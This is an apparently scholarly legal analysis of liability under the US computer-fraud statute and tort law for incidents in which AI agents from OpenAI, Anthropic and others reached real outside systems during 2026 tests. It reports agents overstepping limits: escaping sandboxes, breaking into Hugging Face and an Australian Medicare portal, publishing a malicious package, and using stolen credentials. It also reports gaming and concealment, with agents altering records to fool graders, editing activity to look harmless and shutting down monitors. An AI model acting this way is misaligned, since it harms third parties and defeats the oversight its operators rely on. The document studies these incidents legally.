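Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet was "NOT okay". It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

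A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning identified the company as real.

Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Suppose a human tester had taken Claude's place. Her employer told her that every machine she could reach was part of the exercise, and she broke into a server that turned out to belong to a stranger. She intended to access the server, but she did not know the access was unauthorised because she thought she had permission.

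A mistake about the facts generally excuses a criminal defendant if it means she lacked the mental state the offence requires. The tester is in the same position as the person who received a publisher's email by mistake. She would be guilty only if (a)(2) is read to require intent for the access alone, and even then the Justice Department's charging policy should protect her.

The tester meant to break into a practice server with its owner's permission, which is not a crime, so she had no criminal intent that the law could transfer to the stranger's server. A prosecutor might compare her to a gunman who aims at one person and kills another, but the gunman is guilty of murder because killing his intended victim would also have been a crime.

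The tester would normally lose the excuse of mistake if she realised that the company was real and kept going, as Opus 4.7 did. She might still have an argument if she had decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, as the model did in two of the four runs, since companies do hire people to attack their live systems. A tester who reasoned like Mythos 5 would be harder to judge. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if she knew it, but someone who considers the evidence and reaches the wrong conclusion has not deliberately avoided the truth.

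Nobody can prosecute Claude, so the relevant mistake is the one Anthropic's staff made. The tester intended to enter the stranger's server but was wrong about having permission. Anthropic's staff thought no stranger's server was within reach, so they did not intend to access one, which gives them a defence on either reading of (a)(2).

A person who tricks an innocent human being into committing a crime is guilty of that crime. Anthropic told its models something false, but the company believed it was true. Its legal position would be different if its staff had learned of the connection and let the tests continue. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real, but this does not show that the staff knew, because nobody had read the log that recorded it.

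This also limits Ohm's suggestion to replace "AI agent" with "employee" when reading the companies' reports. An employee in OpenAI's test would have known that Hugging Face was off limits, but one in Anthropic's test might have been innocent for most of the run.

### Meta and the British government's test

Meta also disclosed an incident, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists it among the companies whose models left their test environments during hacking tasks. If Meta's staff, like Anthropic's, did not know that the models could reach other companies' computers, the question of intent has the same answer for both companies.

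The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It found that they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of these actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

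Here the institute was the operator, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the developers. On the extension view, the attempts were the institute's and not the developers', since the institute set the task and ran the agents. That seems right about who was acting, although the developers may have known more about how their models were likely to behave. Because the connection was deliberate, the institute cannot say it thought real targets were out of reach, but this does not prove that it intended an attack.

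### Agents that were looking for statistics

In September the research lab Transluce identified three cases in which OpenAI's agents had tried to hack websites while doing routine data collection. *The New York Times* reported at least four such incidents from May and June. Transluce's three targets were an Australian public health website, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the public statistics site Data USA, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which quotes both Transluce and the *Times*. OpenAI confirmed all three cases.

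The agents' instructions had nothing to do with hacking, but when the agents had trouble getting data from the sites, they turned to hacking techniques. Transluce found only a few attempts in each case and no evidence that any had worked. The CFAA punishes attempts as well as completed offences, but a person is normally guilty of an attempt only if they meant to commit the crime, and OpenAI had asked only for data.

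Transluce also published tens of thousands of queries in which AI agents seem to have used an outside web service to get around access limits. In the earliest case, from 6 March, an agent requested Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly, then tried one workaround after another. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, leaving a user's access key in a public log in the process.

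These cases resemble the first weeks of Swartz's downloads more than the Hugging Face break-in does. His script also requested documents in bulk, and he found another route when a website blocked him. Many of the agents' requests would probably not be crimes after *Van Buren*, whether a person or an agent made them. Requesting a public page too often does not bypass a closed gate, and some of the limits may have been what Kerr calls "speed bumps". Trying to exploit a flaw in a library's website, which Swartz's script did not do, is more serious.

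Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords.

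Reports differ on what the agent did at a second agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) cites Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, as saying that the contact was normal access to public information. In both accounts, the only confirmed entry was to the Medicare portal.

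Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). Prosecutors could have said the same about Swartz in October 2010. OpenAI might argue that its agent had permission to be there because the portal was open to the public. A good reply might draw on *Morris*, where the court held that using a public-facing program for something other than its intended function could be unauthorised. A form for requesting statistics is not meant to run a visitor's commands on the server.

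OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach is a fair ground for criticism, but it cannot show what anyone at the company wanted or knew in June. OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a wider review of its models' behaviour. It then waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the next day. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

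### The incidents beside Swartz's downloads

The table compares the three best-documented sets of intrusions with the facts of Swartz's case. "Foresight" and "concealment" refer to the operator unless the entry names the agents.

| | Swartz, 2010–11 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Download JSTOR articles | Write attacks on flaws in test software | Break into a fictional target and find a hidden flag | Research medical spending |
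| Foresight | Chose the target and the method | Expected break-ins on test machines only; had seen agents break into its internal systems | Thought the tests had no internet access | No sign that it expected a break-in |
| Concealment | False names, changed addresses, hidden laptop | None reported by staff; agents sometimes altered records to fool automated graders | None reported | None reported, but a month's delay in giving notice |
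| Information taken | About 4.8 million article downloads | Credentials, four private code repositories, private test data | Credentials; access to several hundred rows of live data | Aggregate statistics, file names, parts of program files |
| Harm | Server failures at JSTOR; MIT cut off for three days | Compromised servers, an altered repository, costs of the response | Three organisations breached; harmful package run on 15 systems | A test file written; a forensic investigation |
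| Who disclosed | JSTOR noticed the downloads; MIT found the laptop | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI identified itself five days later | Anthropic | OpenAI told the agency; Albanese told the public |

The rows on information and harm concern the act, and the comparison is mixed. Swartz copied far more, but he could lawfully read the articles through Harvard, while the agents took credentials and private code that no outsider had permission to see. His downloads seem to have disrupted a service more than the Medicare breach did. The agents' entry into private servers is the clearer case of unauthorised access.

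The rows on instruction and foresight concern the operator's state of mind, and on these Swartz's position is weaker than the companies'. He chose JSTOR and dealt with each block himself, whereas no one at OpenAI or Anthropic chose the organisations their agents entered. Among the companies' cases, the hacking tests are worse for the operator than the Medicare task, because an operator that orders a break-in has at least thought about break-ins. The Medicare agent's conduct is closest to Swartz's, but its instructions give a prosecutor the least evidence of intent.

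Concealment is evidence of the operator's state of mind only if the operator did the concealing, as Swartz did when he wrote the tricks into his script. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that automated graders would not notice their cheating. The same tampering by a human tester would have shown a guilty mind, but the models' tampering is not evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, since the staff were among the people who might have read the records.

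Disclosure comes after the act and usually proves neither element. A prosecutor may reasonably be more lenient with a company that reports itself, as Anthropic did, than with a person the police have to catch. The companies differ most on foresight. Anthropic thought its tests were sealed and had apparently seen nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its own network.

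## Recklessness and what operators could foresee

Restarting hacking tests two days after agents took over part of the company network looks reckless, whatever the company intended, and many people would blame OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in on that ground alone. The CFAA provision that punishes someone who "recklessly causes damage", § 1030(a)(5)(B), is narrower than that phrase suggests.

### Where the word "recklessly" falls

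The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries, divides the offence into three elements, and prosecutors must prove each one beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.
2. As a result of that access, the defendant recklessly impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.
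3. The computer was of a kind the statute protects.

Recklessness appears only in the element about damage. Someone who breaks into a hospital's server to look around, knowing that this might knock out the booking system, commits the offence if the system goes down. An operator who knowingly runs a serious risk that an agent will break into the server does not commit it, because the entry itself must be intentional.

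The order of events also doesn't fit the statute, which describes a person who intentionally gains access and is then reckless about what happens inside. With an AI agent, the operator makes the reckless decision when starting the run, before the agent has gained access to anything.

The neighbouring offences don't cover careless access, because (C) also requires intentional access and (A) requires intentional damage. The Senate report that the court used in *Morris* contrasted intentional access with access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless", so Congress seems to have left out careless access deliberately.

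Cohen and colleagues argue that (a)(5)(B) could apply to a company like OpenAI, relying on the Morris worm case and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021). In *Bowen*, a remote software update had caused unintended damage to a car, and a federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. But Porsche meant its update to reach the car, just as Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers. The cases show that a defendant who intends the access can be liable for damage nobody wanted, but not what happens when nobody intended the access.

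Cohen and colleagues also cite an executive order of 2 June 2026, which tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An order about priorities cannot remove an element of a crime. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies using AI agents, acknowledges that the order does not widen the CFAA.

*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replies that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone". Voss points out that nobody at OpenAI intended any access to Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who told Johnson he would not look to a CFAA charge, also doubts that amending the law would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. That doubt seems excessive, since Congress could make it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access by any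 program, whether a worm, a script or an AI agent. Such a law would be as neutral as the present one.

Voss and Bailey are right about the statute as it stands. The reckless-damage count against Swartz had the opposite weakness, since he plainly meant to access JSTOR but may not have known that he might crash its servers. What OpenAI foresaw could still matter a great deal to a civil claim that requires less than intent, and to anyone deciding how much to blame the company.

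### What OpenAI had reason to expect

Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk, so the evidence has to show what someone at OpenAI knew before agents reached the internet on 8 July.

Voss thinks OpenAI's own researchers had predicted the break-in. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test two months earlier, and two of its sixteen authors worked at OpenAI. Academics designed the test, while the companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

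In each exercise, an agent must use one assigned flaw to obtain a secret string (a flag). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them without using the assigned flaw. Agents that did this had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, an agent decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ones.

This is a weaker prediction than Voss suggests. Those agents found another way into the software they had been told to attack, but they did not break into anyone else's. Wang and colleagues did note, however, that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. A careful reader could have combined these findings and asked what else an agent might attack when an exercise had no solution. If nobody at OpenAI asked that question, the paper supports a charge of negligence better than one of recklessness.

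The paper also reports that when the researchers switched OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit. In 88.2 per cent of cases they stopped the agent before it used any tools, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. Voss concludes that OpenAI had measured how well its filters worked, published the result and then run the July tests without them.

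That is accurate, but the filters had also stopped the legitimate exercises, so a test with them on would have measured the filters and revealed little about the model. The experiment shows that OpenAI knew what protection it was removing, but not whether it had a good enough reason to remove it.

The company's experience with its own agents is stronger evidence. OpenAI describes several warnings in its technical report, most of them involving Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the test machines:

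- In late May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents made Artifactory crash. The next day, investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the known routes and removed a shared credential before it resumed testing on 7 July.

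The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team did know, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July incident were unaware of the message board or its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees of a bank knew, but other courts have been wary of that approach. Combining knowledge this way fits recklessness especially badly, since the employee who understood the danger may have had no part in the decision to take the risk.

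OpenAI's explanation has a weakness, though. About a week before the decision to restart, the company's own responders to the June alert had already recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board.

Agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, in one case to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a link to the July break-in. It does not say that anyone noticed the May activity at the time. If anyone did, this would be the most direct warning, because it involved another company's service.

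Press reports suggest that some employees were used to models escaping their sandboxes. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed employee who told *TIME* that models "have broken out of sandboxes before" and that staff always try to patch the holes. It also cites Reuters reports that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own report, but here they are consistent with it.

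### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so it does not have to show that the company meant to enter Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

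If the figure is right, OpenAI often lost control of agents. But the complaint's introduction does not date the incidents, define a loss of control or give the number that affected outsiders. An escape that OpenAI discovered in August, while searching old records, is not evidence of what anyone there knew on 7 July. The state blames OpenAI for the missing detail, accusing it of refusing to hand over fuller information.

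The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference could decide a case about recklessness, because a company must see a sign to ignore it but may miss one through carelessness alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly summarises the technical report as showing that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them. The June alert is the clearest example of a warning that staff saw but underestimated.

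Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it weakens a defence based on lack of foresight, because a danger that the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee.

### The crash-test defence

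The best defence of OpenAI's decision is an analogy that Voss has seen several people make. Engineers who take the brakes off a car for a crash test do not commit a crime when it crashes. On this reasoning, OpenAI likewise had to remove its filters to measure the most its models could do, so that it could design suitable protections before releasing them.

This defence bears on recklessness because recklessness covers only unjustified risks. OpenAI also tried to contain the agents, first with the sandbox and then with the repairs to Artifactory, and as Voss points out, failing to contain them isn't the same as not trying.

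The analogy works only while the car stays on the test track. By 7 July, OpenAI's agents had already escaped containment once. Engineers who fix the gap and restart the agents two days later have made an effort, but they have also learned that the agents can escape. They would need a good reason to think that the rest of the containment was stronger, and the agents escaped again within a day.

A model can also be monitored while it is tested without its filters. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automated review system from its commercial products on records of the break-in and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A monitor looking only for escapes could have run during the test without stopping the agents from attacking their assigned targets. This later check shows that a precaution was available, but not whether anyone had realised how much it was needed.

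Voss compares the incident with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona is an offence of recklessness. The wording of the law was therefore not the only obstacle to charging Uber. Prosecutors could blame the driver instead, whereas nobody had a comparable role in OpenAI's test.

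The published evidence supports a credible argument that OpenAI was reckless when it resumed testing. It knew agents could defeat its internal controls, and at least one team knew the agents had reached the internet. The argument is weaker if the people who approved the restart believed they had fixed the problem. It is much harder to argue that Anthropic was reckless, because it thought its tests were sealed.

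### Whether a second incident proves knowledge

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks only the first company to have such an incident can plead ignorance. He told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, the operator's state of mind is "at a minimum knowing". If he is right, repeated incidents might establish the required mental element where recklessness would not be enough.

Earlier incidents change what an operator can claim. Alston & Bird think knowledge or intent is hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but they assume no similar incidents have happened before. Ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could change their analysis. An operator that keeps making the same repair also finds it harder to argue that the remaining risk is small or justified.

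Knowing that something may happen is still different from knowing that it will. Suppose a laboratory learns that about one test run in 20,000 ends with an agent breaking into a stranger's computer, which is close to the rate Anthropic found (six runs in 141,006). A break-in is very unlikely in any single run. But if the laboratory plans another 100,000 runs under the same conditions, it should expect about five break-ins, and the chance of none is less than 1 per cent if the runs are independent.

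Kajunju could reply that the laboratory then knows, to a practical certainty, that its agents will break into something. This is the strongest version of his argument. Whether a break-in "may" or "will" happen can depend on whether one looks at a single run or a whole programme of tests. But the law does not normally treat a statistical forecast as knowledge of a particular event. A contractor who builds a long tunnel can be almost sure from past projects that somebody will get hurt, but if he takes proper precautions, nobody says that he knowingly injured the worker who breaks a leg.

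The forecast also depends on nothing changing between runs. A laboratory that has found and closed the connection to the internet has some reason to expect fewer escapes. Kajunju's argument therefore applies much better to an operator that carries on as before than to one that stops, as Anthropic did when it halted its hacking tests in July.

Even near-certainty that an agent will escape does not by itself prove a CFAA violation, because the statute requires intentional access and the laboratory may strongly want to prevent the escape. Each repeated incident makes recklessness easier to prove, but the incidents are evidence of intent only if they suggest that the operator has come to want the break-ins, perhaps because they produce better results.

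### Operators who avoid the logs

An operator might prefer not to know something if knowing it can lead to liability. The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to stop people from escaping liability this way. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

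The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Such a defendant counts as knowing the fact. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, which is easier to prove because it requires only that the defendant know of a substantial and unjustified risk.

Alston & Bird suggest that the doctrine could apply to an organisation that deploys highly capable agents while deliberately avoiding questions about how they do their work. Unread logs alone would not be enough. Nobody can read the full record of every test run, and Anthropic's staff had no reason to think any of them involved a real company. OpenAI's staff misjudged an alert in June, but they did investigate it rather than avoid it.

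Suppose instead that a manager suspects an agent is inside another company's network, turns off the alerts, and tells staff not to open the logs until the test is over. That would probably satisfy both parts of the legal test. The timing matters because a person can be blind only to a fact that already exists, and when the operator starts a run, there is no break-in yet. But agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems for several days, which is long enough for an operator to become suspicious and decide not to look.

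The doctrine establishes knowledge, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional. That argument would be fairly persuasive for any access after the manager turned off the alerts, because someone who in effect knows that an agent is inside a stranger's server, and could stop it, is choosing to keep it there.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record how they assessed the risk before reducing any safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They say this record can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. It could also help the other side, because explaining why a risk was acceptable proves that the company knew of it. A careful company may therefore create more evidence against itself than one that never assesses the risk. The doctrine of wilful blindness corrects this only in extreme cases, since it does not cover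 an operator who simply never wondered about the risk.

### Three operators and the same break-in

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a parcel company's private server, copies a list of customers and corrupts part of the delivery database. The company loses well over $5,000. Any of three operators might have been running the agent.

| Operator | Intent to access | Recklessness about the damage | Likely result under (a)(5)(B) |
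|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory surprised by its first escape | No | No | No offence |
| The same laboratory after a fifth incident | No, unless it has come to want the break-ins | Probably | No offence, despite the recklessness |
| A user who told the agent to get the list "by any means" | Yes, if the user knew the list was private and accepted a break-in | Depends on what the user knew about the agent | Possible offence |

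The laboratory that was surprised by its agent had sealed off its test and paid an outside firm to check the seal. It did not intend the agent to enter anyone's server and was not aware of a serious risk that the agent would. If the firm did a poor job, the parcel company might have a claim for negligence.

After five incidents, the laboratory knows that its agents escape and sometimes damage what they find. Each time, it has patched the hole and started again. A jury could easily call that reckless, but it would still have to acquit the laboratory under (a)(5)(B), because the laboratory never intended the agent to enter the parcel company's server or any other outside computer. If internal emails showed that staff had left a hole open to see how the agent performed against real companies, the laboratory would have intended the break-in and could not use this defense.

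The user, a sales manager at a rival firm, has never built or tested an AI model. The manager knew that the list was confidential and that the parcel company would not hand it over. "By any means" can be a figure of speech, but if there was no lawful way to get the list, the instruction is good evidence that the manager accepted a break-in as part of the plan.

Alston & Bird think a court might ask whether unauthorised access was a sufficiently foreseeable result of a vague instruction. Foreseeability is too low a standard for a crime of intent, because a manager who gave such an instruction in the mistaken belief that the list was on a public website might also have been able to foresee trouble. The prosecution should have to prove that the manager meant the agent to get past the login if necessary.

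The prosecutor would also have to prove that the manager was reckless about the damage, which might be difficult if the manager had no idea that a copying job could corrupt a database. But the prosecutor could instead charge the manager under (a)(2), which requires no damage. The manager, who typed one sentence, would therefore be easier to convict than a laboratory that had lost control of its agents five times.

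## Liability that does not depend on intent

If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may care more about who pays for the repairs than about convicting anyone. Civil law often makes one party pay for what another did, regardless of what the payer intended. Criminal law has a doctrine that looks similar and covers people who commit crimes through a child or an animal, but that doctrine still depends on intent.

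### Children, animals and employees

A man who sends a five-year-old into a shop to take a phone has stolen the phone. The child is too young to commit a crime, so courts call the child an "innocent agent" (here, "agent" means someone who acts for another) and treat the theft as the man's. The same is true if he trains a dog to snatch handbags. Federal law includes a version of this rule in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person had done it directly.

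*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws on this doctrine, among others, to trace an AI system's actions back to the people behind it. The doctrine can apply even if the software is as innocent as the child. But the man is guilty because he wanted the phone. If he sends the child out for milk and the child also brings back a phone, he has not stolen it. The doctrine would therefore help convict the sales manager who told an agent to get a rival's customer list "by any means", but not a laboratory that never wanted a break-in.

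Civil law is tougher on people who keep animals. Animals cannot be sued, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, so an injured person sues the keeper. The American Law Institute's summary of tort law, which American courts often follow, makes the owner of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it does. The same applies to a domestic animal if the owner has reason to know it is unusually dangerous, and to livestock that stray onto a neighbour's land. Straying livestock are a fair comparison for an agent in a stranger's server, since nobody sent them there and the owner was responsible for the fence. But these rules cover physical harm, so a court that applied them to copied passwords would be making new law.

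Vicarious liability is a more promising model. An employer must usually compensate the victims of wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. Johnson reports that Paul Ohm suggested at a Senate hearing replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". That substitution works better here than in criminal law. If a team of human testers at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, Hugging Face would have had a strong claim against OpenAI without having to show that any manager knew. Breaking into computers would have been the testers' job, and they would have done it to improve the company's results.

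Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes widely on AI liability, replies that a model is not an employee. In his example, a nightclub whose bouncer beats up a customer may have to pay even if it hired him carefully and told him to be gentle, because rough handling is a risk of that kind of work. If the club replaced him with a machine that did the same thing, the rule about employees would not apply, and the customer would normally have to prove that the club was careless or the machine defective. Weil is right about current law, but Ohm's test is still useful because it shows that a company can shed a liability by giving a person's job to software.

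Vicarious liability does not make a company criminally liable for a break-in that no employee intended. Since 1909, the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to convict a corporation for its employees' crimes, but somebody at the company must have had the guilty mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the rule that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

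Roman law offers a precedent for holding owners liable for agents that are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang describe the *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to manage. Since slaves were not legal persons, their creditors sued the master. He owed the full debt if he had ordered the transaction. If it merely related to the slave's management of the fund, he owed no more than the fund was worth. A modern version might tie an operator's liability to the money and access it gave its agent. That would work for an agent that overspends on office supplies but poorly for one that hacks, because an agent with a tiny budget can do enormous damage.

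### Three proposals for closing the gap

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced, unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers liable for harm without proof of fault. Blasting is already treated this way, so a company that sets off explosives pays for the damage however careful it was. Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, so that there is money to compensate victims and developers pay premiums that rise with the danger.

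Weil worries most about a disaster so large that the company responsible could never pay for it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage such a risk if the company would be bankrupt either way. He therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. Under this approach, a court considering the Hugging Face incident could take into account the harm the same failure might have caused with a more capable model, as well as the repair bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) makes the same comparison with explosives and toxic chemicals. It adds that victims "can't prove what they can't see", since the company holds the evidence of carelessness.

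One objection is that insurers cannot price a catastrophe that has never happened. If they refused to offer cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, or only the richest companies could meet the requirement. The objection is weaker for break-ins like those of 2026. Anthropic's three incidents came from six of 141,006 test runs, and insurers already sell policies against hacking, so they have some basis for setting a premium. A harder problem for Weil's approach is that courts have built the abnormal-danger doctrine around physical injury and damage. Hugging Face lost private data and its engineers' time, so compensating it under this doctrine would probably require legislation.

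In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that people and companies that build or use AI programs should be judged by objective standards, which compare what they did with what the law requires of a reasonable person. Many laws make liability depend on intent, so a company that uses software with no intent could otherwise end up immune. Ayres and Balkin think a company should not owe the public less care because it has replaced a human being with a program. In some areas of law, their approach would mean a duty of care, and in others a presumption that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

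A negligence rule would rightly put pressure on OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests. A claimant could ask whether a reasonable laboratory would have restarted them as soon as OpenAI did, whatever the people who approved the restart believed. But the claimant would first have to know what the laboratory did. Hugging Face could see activity on its own servers, but not OpenAI's alerts or the discussions about whether to stop. OpenAI published much of this voluntarily. A company that expected a negligence claim might publish less, which is why the Future of Life Institute prefers strict liability.

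The presumption that foreseeable results are intended is more dangerous in criminal law. Courts would treat a laboratory that should have predicted an escape as if it had intended it, even though a statute about intentional access covers only laboratories that did.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Daniel Gervais and John Nay start from whose act it was rather than who was at fault, and attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues, lawyers writing for businesses, present Gervais and Nay's paper as a framework for civil liability in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026). They introduce it by asking whether a developer, deployer or user can escape liability by blaming the machine's autonomy. Limiting the idea to civil claims removes much of the difficulty with the bot that robs a bank, since nobody goes to prison for an intent that a court attributed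 to them.

But attributing the conduct to "the people behind it" does not settle which people are liable. This hardly matters in a laboratory's own test, because one company built and ran the agent. It matters a great deal when one party runs an agent that another built, as when a shopper uses Perplexity's assistant or the British government's AI Security Institute runs a model made by Anthropic. The shopper faces liability if the law attributes the act to everyone involved, and if it instead looks to whoever had the most control, the parties will argue about control, as Amazon and Perplexity already do.

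Mukherjee and Chang offer a method for dividing blame. They imagine a user who asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot, on its own, launches a swarm of "ScraperBots" that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, the user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool. Under their method, the court would examine how the system works and map who influenced what. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care.

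The safety features are good evidence because people chose them. The software's apparent purpose is a much weaker stand-in for the operator's intent. OpenAI's agents persistently sought the test answers, but that persistence came from training, which may not have produced what anyone at OpenAI wanted. A court that used it as evidence of the company's intent would repeat the mistake of treating the software's purpose as its operator's.

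### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has already adopted part of this approach. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

This is narrower than strict liability. The section only stops an AI company from arguing that the model, rather than the company, was responsible. The claimant must still prove everything that the claim normally requires, which in a negligence case means that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have predicted the harm, or say that other people were partly to blame.

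The distinction matters most for claims that require a state of mind. Suppose a statute covers people who *knowingly* enter someone else's computer, and a company whose agent broke in replies that none of its staff knew. A claimant could argue that this is the forbidden defence reworded. The company seems to have the better reading, because it is denying something the claimant has to prove, and a rule against a defence does not normally remove part of the claim. Nor would the company need to mention the agent's autonomy. Section 1714.46 therefore puts the extension view into law for civil cases, at least for the act itself, but the claimant must still prove knowledge.

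### Two suits over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small legal nonprofit, was the first to test section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's counterpart to the CFAA, on the Hugging Face break-in. The section covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or "causes" it "to be accessed". LASST sued OpenAI's company and the foundation that controls it in San Francisco Superior Court, in a complaint dated 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 and also accuses it of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code.

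The words about causing access help LASST because it does not have to show that OpenAI itself entered the servers. The Ninth Circuit read the same words narrowly in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and decided that the user had caused the access. In OpenAI's case there was no outside user, since OpenAI set the task and ran the agents. A state court is also free to read a state statute differently from a federal one.

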